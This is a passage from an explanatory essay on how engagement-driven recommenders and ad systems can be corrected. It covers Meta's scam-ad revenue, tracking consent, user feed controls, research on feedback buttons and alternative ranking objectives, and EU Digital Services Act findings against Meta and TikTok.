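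Researchers have been able to study such losses partly because Apple has, since April 2021, made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refuse. Wernerfelt and colleagues tested the value of this kind of data in an experiment with Meta's advertisers. Without it, the median cost of gaining a customer rose by more than a third, and small advertisers were among the worst affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research by Deisenroth and others, who found that a fall in the effectiveness of digital advertising led to higher prices and more concentrated markets in the United States. Meta employees worked on both the Wernerfelt and Deisenroth studies.

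Another study of Apple's prompt found a benefit. Bian, Pagel and colleagues compared American neighbourhoods with different shares of iPhone users. Where the share was 10% higher, complaints about financial fraud fell by about 3% after the change, likely because criminals had less personal data to misuse. The records that help the shoemaker find people with wide feet can also help a fraudster find people who are likely to believe him.

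Artificial intelligence has since made ads cheaper to produce as well as to target. On its second-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) said that nine million small businesses were using at least one of its AI ad-creation tools. These tools help the shoemaker, but they also help advertisers who have no real product to sell.

### Scam ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to another document, Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, or four or five for each of the more than three billion people who use its apps daily. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Horwitz's report and later articles from the prize-winning series.

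Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that the true figure was lower because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give that figure. The $16 billion also includes revenue from ads for illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it overstates revenue from fraud alone. According to the documents, the higher-risk scam ads bring in about $7 billion a year.

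Some fraudulent ads got through the auction because Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose the software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and its estimates are accurate. Ninety of them are fraudsters, but all 100 can go on advertising. A 90% threshold would stop the fraudsters but also ban ten honest businesses, which would do serious harm if one of them were the shoemaker.

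Meta's compromise was a "penalty bid", which makes suspected fraudsters pay more to win an auction. If the penalty doubled the price of each scam ad and halved their number, Meta would earn as much from them as before. According to Stone, tests showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in total ad revenue. That supports his claim that Meta meant the policy to reduce fraud. But under the policy, Meta still took money from advertisers it considered likely criminals.

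According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad are also likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. The prediction may be accurate, since someone who has believed one promise of easy money may well look at another. The same failure occurred with the student's football clips, but the stakes here are far higher. A person who clicks on a false investment offer wants the investment it describes, so even his revealed preference doesn't justify showing him another fraud.

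Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is around 4% of what the higher-risk scam ads earned in six months, at the rate given in the documents. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. If staff did treat it as one, it was part of the system's encoded objective, just as a rule that a new feed must not reduce time spent would be.

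Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months.

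Horwitz tested the system with ads that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI. They ran for a week and reached over 20,000 people, dozens of whom asked for details.

Regulators and courts are now examining these practices. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the state's examples, an advertiser that used over 2,000 variants of an ad for a supposed Alzheimer's cure, which promised results within 45 days. The state also accuses Meta of opposing rules that would make advertisers prove who they are. Such checks would catch some fraudsters without software having to guess who is honest. In another case, Meta has argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible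 task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content", according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission took a similar view to Rhode Island's. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam ads have received billions of views in the EU, and that Meta neither assessed the risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. The finding is preliminary and Meta can reply. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

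### Who agrees to tracking, and who pays to avoid ads?

One way to find out whether people want targeted ads is to let them refuse. Apple introduced a prompt that let users refuse tracking with one tap, free of charge. Early counts of the share who allowed tracking differed widely, depending on which apps and users they included. The analytics firm Flurry put the share at roughly 11–15% worldwide and 4–6% in the United States, while another firm, AppsFlyer, put it at between about a quarter and a half.

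The answer changes when refusing tracking costs money. Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera studied European news sites that make visitors accept tracking or pay. Most visitors accepted, only a few paid, and the sites lost no traffic. The price was higher than what a site earned from showing ads to a visitor who accepted.

Meta charges Europeans €5.99 a month for Facebook or Instagram without ads, or €7.99 through a phone app. Refusing to pay shows that avoiding the ads is worth less to a user than the fee, but not that she welcomes tracking. The Facebook experiment is consistent with the median user valuing the absence of ads at about $3 a month, and even someone who disliked them that much would be right not to pay.

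European law doesn't leave the matter to price. Under the Digital Markets Act, Meta needs valid consent to combine people's data across its services for advertising, and must give those who refuse an equivalent but less personalised service. Meta has changed what it offers several times:

| Date | Choice for users in the EU |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Accept personalised ads or pay for a version without ads |
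| November 2024 | As before, with a free "less personalised ads" option on a later screen |
| January 2026 | As before, but anyone who chooses ads must now say which kind |

In April 2025 the Commission ruled that the first version broke the law and fined Meta €200 million. Meta has appealed, and says the free option goes beyond what the law requires. Meta (2025) had warned investors that further changes to that option could significantly reduce its European revenue, which suggests that it considers the extra data valuable. It still agreed to the 2026 version. The Commission welcomed the plan and said it would seek evidence on how many people chose each option (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025).

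Consumer groups consider the new version unlawful too. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), their European federation, BEUC, objects that the first screen still asks people to choose between ads and a fee, and that personalised ads are probably the default on the next screen. It called on the Commission to impose regular penalty payments if necessary. Germany's highest civil court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a company misleads people by calling a service free when it profits from their data.

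BEUC's most persuasive complaint is that people who choose less personalised ads may get "ad breaks" that stop them from scrolling. A company doesn't have to interrupt people just because it has less data about them. Meta describes the choice as a "dimmer switch" for the relevance of ads, but it also changes how disruptive the ads are. If most Europeans keep personalised ads, some will have done so because they like them and others to avoid the breaks, and the Commission won't be able to tell the two groups apart from the numbers it collects. A fair test would offer both kinds of ads in the same format, with neither selected in advance.

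## Can users correct a recommender that has them wrong?

Social and video feeds have controls for ordinary posts as well as ads, and these ought to help when the software has misjudged someone. Companies have long accepted that users know best what they want. Frantz (2015), writing for Facebook in *Updated Controls for News Feed*, told users that "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you".

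The simplest control is a button on a single post. In October 2022 Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less", which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta explains elsewhere that pressing "Show less" lowers the ranking score of similar posts only temporarily. YouTube also lets people block a channel or delete videos from their history. TikTok has let users reset their recommendations since 2023, and Instagram has done so since 2024.

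A reset would help the woman whose music profile was still full of ballads from her divorce. It would help the student with the football clips less, because if he keeps watching every clip he is offered, the app will soon rebuild the same profile.

Using the buttons can also be a chore. A journalist at The Markup described visiting their son's YouTube page to press "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos. The journalist called this "hand-to-hand combat with the algorithm" and would rather have picked from a menu of recommenders.

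### Asking in words

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has similarly complained that recommenders learn from what people tap and watch, "but you don't really get to tell it what you want", according to Social Media Today. Language models have made it possible for users to tell a recommender what they want, because the software can now interpret a sentence such as "fewer posts about diets, more about baking".

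Meta first tried this on Threads, its rival to X. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user wrote a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to ask for more or less of something, and that anyone who reposted it got the same change in their own feed. Posting publicly was awkward for personal requests, such as a recovering alcoholic asking for fewer posts about wine. "Your Algo", which followed in June, made requests private, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*.

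| Tool | Launched | How people ask | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | February 2026 | A public post | Three days |
| Your Algo (Threads) | June 2026 | A private request | One, three or seven days |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | October 2026 | An editable list of topics and a chatbot | Added interests get extra weight for a limited period |

(The choice of durations for Your Algo comes from ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization* (2026).)

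Instagram had Your Algorithm before Facebook did, starting with Reels in December 2025 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Facebook's version can also show follow-up questions when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

Some users want a simpler remedy, a chronological feed of the people they follow. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that they were still asking for one while Mosseri was planning to make Your Algorithm easier to reach.

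### What happens to a request

Users can adjust a feed with a written request, but the feed still depends mainly on their behaviour. Facebook first lists a user's interests based on what they do in the app, and the user can then add or remove topics. The system gives an added topic extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.

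Threads labels the posts it shows because of a user's Dear Algo request, according to Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. If the user engages with lots of them, Hayes said, "it should teach the main algo" to keep showing such posts after the request expires. Meta did not say in its announcement of Dear Algo how much weight a request gets relative to other signals while it lasts.

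This arrangement works well for a woman who has just taken up pottery. She asks for pottery and watches a dozen videos about glazes over three days, and her viewing makes the change permanent. The student could ask for less football, and three days might get him through his exam. But a request to see less of something gives him little to engage with, so he can't make the change last as easily. When the request expires, the old records of him watching football clips presumably count as much as before.

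The tool lets people state a preference, but by Hayes's account their later behaviour has the lasting effect. If a man asks for documentaries and then scrolls past them, his recommendations will mostly come to reflect the scrolling.

Meta has practical reasons for relying on behaviour. Behaviour supplies far more data than direct feedback, as Meta (2022) noted when it introduced "Show more" and "Show less". Many requests are also meant to be temporary, such as Meta's examples of wanting more posts during a basketball game or fewer about a TV show that someone hasn't caught up on.

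The companies also have a commercial reason to offer these tools. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes the tools as a way to boost engagement by showing people what they are most likely to consume. They may well help the father with the nursery rhymes, but the student can't use a list of topics to set how long to stay.

### Do the buttons work?

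The best-known test of such controls is *Does This Button Work?* (2022), in which the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, studied 22,722 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. The extension put a "stop recommending" button on videos. For some users, pressing it sent YouTube one of four real signals, such as a dislike, and for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla checked how often later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

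Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations expected from the control group's results. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, pressing "Dislike" 12% and pressing "Not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason not to block a whole subject after one press, but it hardly explains why "Not interested" did so little.

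*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) later reported a much more favourable result. The study used automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic until it filled more of their home page, then tried to get rid of it with a single method. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

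Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues measured a topic's share of the home page, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. Another likely reason is that the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had no tastes of their own, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched videos that contradicted their rejections. The button may therefore work for someone who uses it persistently and also changes her habits.

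Users also have to know about the controls. The same researchers surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

### Holding out against the singer

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes to steer a recommender for a person who, unlike an automated account, has impulses to resist. As in the crisps model, the user has two selves. Her considered self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she then continues. The recommender maximises engagement. It has good statistics on how different kinds of user behave, and after each response it updates the odds that she is of each kind.

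In Shirali's example, a woman opens a music app at work to hear calm music. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Suppose she listens to ten songs when the app plays the singer and four when it plays calm music. If she accepts both whenever the app offers them, the app has no reason to play calm music and can't distinguish her from listeners who came for the singer.

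She therefore has to turn the singer down, but not every time. If she accepts with probability f, recommending the singer brings the app 10f songs on average, while recommending calm music brings it four. The singer is the worse choice for the app if she accepts less than 40% of the time.

Whether she has to refuse anything depends on what the other listeners want. Suppose 80 out of 100 want calm music, 20 want the singer, and everyone refuses what they don't want. Opening with calm music brings the app 80 × 4 = 320 songs, and opening with the singer brings 20 × 10 = 200. The app therefore opens with calm music, and she never has to refuse. If only 60 want calm music and 40 want the singer, the totals are 240 and 400, so the app opens with the singer and she has to refuse the singer to get calm music.

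Say a calm recommendation is worth 10 points to her and one for the singer is worth 8. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 8 points each time. If she refuses the first recommendation, she gets nothing for it and 10 points for each one after that. Both approaches have earned 40 points after five recommendations, and refusing is ahead from then on. In general, refusing pays only if:

number of recommendations she looks ahead > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

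| Value of the singer, if calm music is worth 10 | She must look ahead more than |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 recommendations |
| 8 | 5 recommendations |
| 9.5 | 20 recommendations |

A listener who looks less far ahead will accept the singer every time, and so will adapt to the app's recommendations instead of changing them. Tempting recommendations are hardest to steer away from when they are almost as good as what she wants, because she gives up a lot with each refusal and gains little.

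Shirali shows that a button can shorten the horizon, the number of recommendations a listener needs to look ahead, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The listener can use it to signal her wishes and still listen to the singer up to 40% of the time. If each press takes away half a point, the first recommendation is worth about 0.4 × 8 − 0.5 = 2.7 points instead of zero, and her horizon falls from five recommendations to 3.65.

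This result is a good argument for such buttons, but it depends on the recommender drawing the right conclusion from a press. If "Not interested" has as little effect as Mozilla found, the woman gives up the half point and gets little for it. Shirali also assumes that she knows how much each kind of music is worth to her, and that her considered self always makes the first decision, which is probably not always true of a student at one in the morning.

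The example also supports controls that are temporary or easy to change, like Deezer's mood wheel, because the woman may want to hear the singer all evening once she gets home.

### Rating for other people

Recommenders also use other people's behaviour to choose what each person sees, so users can try to correct one another's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others saw. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost books by authors from marginalised groups.

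Fedorova and colleagues analyse when this can work. In their model, a service sees only some of the possible ratings and keeps only the strongest patterns in them. Suppose thriller readers' ratings form a strong pattern, and those of a few hundred readers of translated horror form a weak one. The service drops the weak pattern and recommends thrillers to the horror readers as well. If enough thriller readers give a horror book high ratings, the horror pattern becomes strong enough to keep, and the horror readers start getting horror recommendations.

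If the boost is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the service misclassifies the thriller readers as horror fans. Between these limits, the horror readers get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The researchers provide a method for finding a suitable boost, but the participants have to share information and agree on the boost.

They also tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model they had trained to recommend young-adult novels. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Real campaigns will rarely recruit that much of the mainstream audience, so this is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that ordinary campaigns succeed.

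These campaigns can give the platform more accurate recommendations and more engagement, even though participants often see them as protests. Some of that engagement doesn't reflect what participants enjoy, because they give ratings out of solidarity rather than taste, as with Lucas's loyal likes on Facebook. The campaigns can help people whose tastes are too rare for the service to learn, but they give the company no reason to change what it maximises.

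### Knowing what to ask for

All these methods assume people know what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can put it into words. The researchers built feeds from posts on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose from tens of thousands of feeds that other people designed.

Each of 400 American participants chose a kind of feed, such as sports or local news, and described in writing what it should contain. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two ways of making a second description. One group answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics that belonged in it and the qualities of a good post. The other group wrote a new description using written guidance that covered much the same points.

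A language model then selected and ranked posts from a set of up to 20,000, once for each description. Participants saw the top 20 posts from both feeds side by side, in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

| | Interview group | Written-guidance group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview produced a significant preference for the new feed, but written guidance didn't. People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in their second feed, up from 50% in their first, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post.

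The interviews often revealed something obvious that a participant had left out. One person wanted to know about current events in "my community" and specified northeast Ohio only when the interviewer asked where that was. Another asked for scores, injuries and trades without naming a sport, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. The participant then named the NFL, NBA, MLB and UFC, and much preferred the second feed. Popowski and colleagues call this problem an "articulation gap".

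Written guidance may have failed because it told people to think about tone and purpose without showing them what they had missed. Some participants hardly changed their descriptions and couldn't tell the two feeds apart. One felt "afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow".

Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions to the ranking software rather than from better self-knowledge. The language model turned the interview answers into a long, structured specification, with examples of excellent, acceptable and unwanted posts, while the other group's descriptions stayed in their own words. Having the model turn those descriptions into the same kind of specification would separate the two effects.

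More detail didn't suit everyone. Some of the 29% who preferred their first feed found the second repetitive. A Star Wars fan got fewer relevant posts after the interview, probably because the extra conditions ruled out many of the available posts and diluted the original request.

The interview also seems to have made people fussier. Interviewed participants rated even the feed they had described beforehand lower than the other group rated theirs. Whether the questions uncovered standards people already had or people formed them during the conversation, what people say they want depends partly on how carefully someone asks.

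Feeds therefore differ from what people want partly because people can't readily say what they want. A company could follow every written request and still show soccer to someone who meant baseball. Facebook's follow-up questions are a step towards interviewing users, and they may prove more useful than an empty box for typing requests.

Popowski and colleagues compared the interview feeds with participants' own first attempts, not with an ordinary engagement-ranked feed, so we don't know whether people would prefer them to what X or Facebook already shows. Participants also judged the feeds only once, within minutes of describing them. Someone who asks for a feed of peer-reviewed health news may like it at first but go back to watching football clips a few days later.

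## Can the objective be changed, and at what cost?

Someone who asks for health news and then goes back to football clips is working against software that still scores the clips higher. The company could instead change the software's objective in several ways, most of them not especially hard to build. The difficulty usually comes later, when a test shows that the new feed is better by some other measure but people use it less.

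### Adding survey answers

YouTube and Meta already use predicted survey answers in ranking. How much difference that makes depends on the weight. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the holiday photo scored 0.185 and the complaint about parking 0.425. Suppose a model trained on survey answers predicts that 70% of viewers would call the photo worth seeing, against 30% for the complaint. The company multiplies that probability by a weight and adds it to the score:

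| Weight on the survey answer | Photo | Complaint | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.425 | Complaint |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.575 | Complaint |
| 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.605 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.725 | Photo |

With a weight of 0.5, the company can truthfully say that it uses surveys, yet these two posts stay in the same order.

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and colleagues summarized what platforms had learned, drawing on a one-day workshop with people from industry and universities. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back to a service, but adding signs of quality or survey answers about individual items can bring back more. One sign of quality is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. They also found that ranking changes can reduce particular bad experiences, such as harassment,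 but seldom change wellbeing enough for a normal test to detect. Some of this evidence comes from the companies, which have more reason to publish successful tests than unsuccessful ones.

Surveys can mislead even when everyone answers honestly, because some groups are more likely to answer than others. Suppose 100 people watch a video. All ten fans among them would call it worth their time, and so would 18 of the other 90, for a total of 28%. If five fans and five of the others answer the survey, and one of those others says yes, the survey shows 60%. A model trained on such answers will repeat the error for millions of people who never answered. The company can correct for this as pollsters do, by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but it has to know which groups those are.

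Surveys are harder to game deliberately than likes, because creators can ask their followers for likes but the company decides who gets a survey question. However, the company also writes the question, and it could choose one whose answers happen to rise with viewing time.

Survey answers reflect what users say they want, as far as the question captures it, while quality ratings reflect the views of whoever wrote the raters' instructions. For example, a rater might mark down a slideshow of a film star's dresses for citing no sources, although its readers only wanted to see the dresses.

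### Watching who comes back

Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to learn what people value without asking them. (Psychologists use "System 1" for quick, impulsive thinking and "System 2" for slow deliberation.) They assume that a session can bring someone back in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile visit lasts. In simplified form:

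rate of visits = usual rate + sum over past sessions of (impulsive pull × fast fade + lasting value × slow fade)

Suppose an evening of celebrity gossip adds 0.5 visits a day at first, and the effect halves every day. An evening of history programmes adds only 0.2 at first, but the effect halves every ten days.

| Days later | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after history |
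|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

In total, the gossip leads to about 0.7 extra visits and the history to 2.9. A company that counted only the next day's visits would choose the gossip.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that software can separate the two effects if it has enough data on when people arrive. They tested the method on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes, so we don't know how well the model fits real people. Spotify's podcast formula, which counts the days a listener returns to a show, is the nearest equivalent a company has tried on its customers.

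The obvious problem is that this method would count a slow-fading habit as lasting value. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people's habits stayed changed for weeks after the payments stopped. The method would also count the daily visits of a student who wishes TikTok didn't exist but opens it because her friends are there. Companies have their own reasons to want people to come back, so they could easily adopt the method, but it would do little to restrain them.

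### Ranking by values that users choose

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users say which values they wanted their feed to express. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supported each value. Users set a slider between −1 and 1 for each value, and the software multiplied each score by the matching slider setting and added up the results.

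Suppose a woman sets her sliders to 1 for caring, 0.5 for achievement, −1 for power and zero for everything else. A post about a neighbour's food drive scores 5 for caring and 1 for achievement, so its weighted total is 5.5. A boast about a promotion scores 6 for achievement and 3 for power, so its total is zero. A good joke scores 4 for pleasure and nothing else, so its total is also zero. Jokes will appear far down her feed unless she thinks to raise the pleasure slider.

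The scoring seems sound. On 4,562 posts that people had rated, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared pairs of feeds, each made from about 270 posts that X had picked for them. One feed showed the 20 posts that ranked highest on a value the person held strongly, and the other showed the top 20 in X's order. People identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% for caring, but only 47% for the value of not upsetting other people. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and about 62% if they had moved more.

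So the sliders have an effect that people can see. But the experiments tested whether people could recognize that effect, not whether they would prefer to read the new feed or would use it less.

Forty-seven participants could move all 19 sliders. The order of their feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That may be true, but the sliders don't let a person say that she likes her brother's posts or follows cycling, and any ranking that ignores such things will look different from X's.

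This method leaves more to the user than the others here, and choosing values takes more thought than clicking. She was still reordering only the posts that X's engagement-based feed had already selected.

### Steering towards a publisher's norms

A newspaper may want its recommender to reflect its editors' judgement. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a method, NAILS, that adjusts a finished model without retraining it. If each article belongs to one category, the rule is:

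new score = predicted chance that the reader picks the article × (desired share of its category ÷ current share)

Suppose the model gives 40% of its recommendations to sport and 20% to news, and the editors want the reverse. NAILS halves the score of every sports article and doubles that of every news article:

| Reader | Football report | Election report |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional sports reader, before | 10% | 6% |
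| Occasional sports reader, after | 5% | 12% |
| Devoted fan, before | 30% | 2% |
| Devoted fan, after | 15% | 4% |

The software then rescales each reader's scores to add up to 100%. The newspaper recommends more news overall, but the fan still sees football first. Another setting blends the old and new scores, so editors can apply only part of the change.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on records from over a million readers of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, whose publisher employs some of the researchers. They measured accuracy by how reliably the model scored articles people had clicked above those they had ignored. The model became slightly more accurate when it aimed for the mix of topics in editors' lists, perhaps because the editors already knew roughly what people read. Aiming for equal space for every topic generally made it less accurate.

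NAILS changed individual readers' lists only modestly. On a measure where zero is a perfect match with the editors' mix, the average top ten improved from 3.80 to 3.42, while CaliRec, an older method, reached 0.50. But NAILS came closer to the editors' mix than CaliRec when the researchers combined all readers' lists. That would suit a publisher who wants a balanced paper overall and doesn't mind if some people read mostly sport.

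The researchers describe the effect on engagement as minimal, but they measured only predictions of past clicks. Nobody has yet tested NAILS on live readers, who might open fewer articles or gradually stop reading over a year.

These norms are the publisher's. Readers who chose the paper for its editors' judgement may welcome them, but someone who visits for the football hasn't asked for more election coverage. The formula would also work with any other target, including one set by an owner with political ambitions.

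### Moving hostility down the feed

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reported a field experiment in *Science* that changed people's feeds to benefit society rather than the individual reader. The experiment ran without X's involvement during the 2024 US presidential campaign, using a browser extension that 1,256 X users installed. A language model looked for posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved these down the feed for some users and up for others.

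After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts on X felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to around three years of change in American attitudes. People who saw more of the hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while using X.

The feed that Milli and colleagues built from participants' own answers about what they wanted kept most of the attacks on the reader's political opponents. The participants hadn't asked for less hostility, so a ranking that follows users' wishes can differ from one meant to calm politics. A company might reasonably decide to do some of both, but it couldn't justify calming politics by saying that its users want it.

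### What the changes cost in use

In November 2020 *The New York Times* described how Facebook had handled one such trade-off. The company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to rank the bad ones lower. Users saw fewer bad posts, but they opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in place and did not reduce visits. Facebook approved that version, using the survey to change the ranking but limiting the change to avoid losing visits.

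Other experiments give a mixed picture. People used Facebook and Instagram less with chronological feeds, while the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested hardly changed use. Three other changes had these effects:

| Change | What happened to use |
|---|---|
| Facebook: far fewer notifications | Fell at first, but was higher after about a year |
| Spotify: podcasts chosen by expected return visits | Fewer first plays, but more listening in total |
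| X: hostile posts moved up or down for ten days | No significant change in how often people liked or reposted what they saw |

The result for hostile posts doesn't rule out a loss of engagement, since people can like the same share of posts while reading fewer of them. An earlier study that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite also found no measurable loss of engagement from moving anti-democratic posts down the feed.

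The notification test shows why a short experiment can exaggerate the harm from changing the objective. A company that judged this change after two weeks would have rejected it, because people miss the extra reminders at once but may need months to notice that the remaining ones are worth opening.

Better feeds may not always pay for themselves. When a recommender has someone's taste wrong, as with the father's nursery rhymes, fixing the error gives the user a reason to come back. But the student with the football clips wants to leave earlier. In the crisps model, removing the pull shortens his visits, and nothing makes up for the lost viewing. A free app that let him stop would probably lose advertising revenue for as long as he used it.

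Long tests raise an ethical problem too, because some users have to go without the improvement. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg. TikTok had withheld measures against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022, was in that group and had seen one video after another about sadness and suicide.

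### What European law asks for

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means using data about the particular person. The rule restricts the data that version can use, but not the objective it optimizes. An app could comply by showing everyone in Germany the videos that keep Germans watching longest. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

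The option of a non-profiled feed also has to stay on once someone has chosen it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam because Meta's apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to respect the choice.

Two other articles of the Act go further. As Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains, Article 34 obliges large platforms to assess the risks of their design, and Article 35 obliges them to reduce those risks by reasonable and effective means. The European Commission relied on the Act in several findings in 2026:

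| Date | Company | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender |
| July | Meta | Infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts |
| November | TikTok | Long runs of similar videos in the "For You" feed |

Like the Commission's finding on Meta's scam ads, these are accusations, not decisions, and the companies can still reply. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the July case against Meta is based on an alleged failure to do enough about risks to users' mental health.

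The November case comes closest to challenging an encoded objective. The European Commission complains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters they had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin reports that the officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" ones, which seem harmless one at a time.

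The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as how long they watch. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

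The Commission can ask TikTok to use different evidence of what people want without imposing its own taste. If a girl presses "not interested" and the videos keep coming, only her own wishes are at stake. The objection that the Commission is imposing its taste has more force against the idea that a long run of sad videos is harmful in itself, since a grieving man may find them a comfort. The two demands can also conflict. If a girl with an eating disorder explicitly asked for "what I eat in a day" videos, TikTok would have to choose between following her stated preference and breaking up the series.

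In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend things to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by adding a survey term with a weight of 0.5, which would still leave the parking complaint first.

### An opt-out for American teenagers

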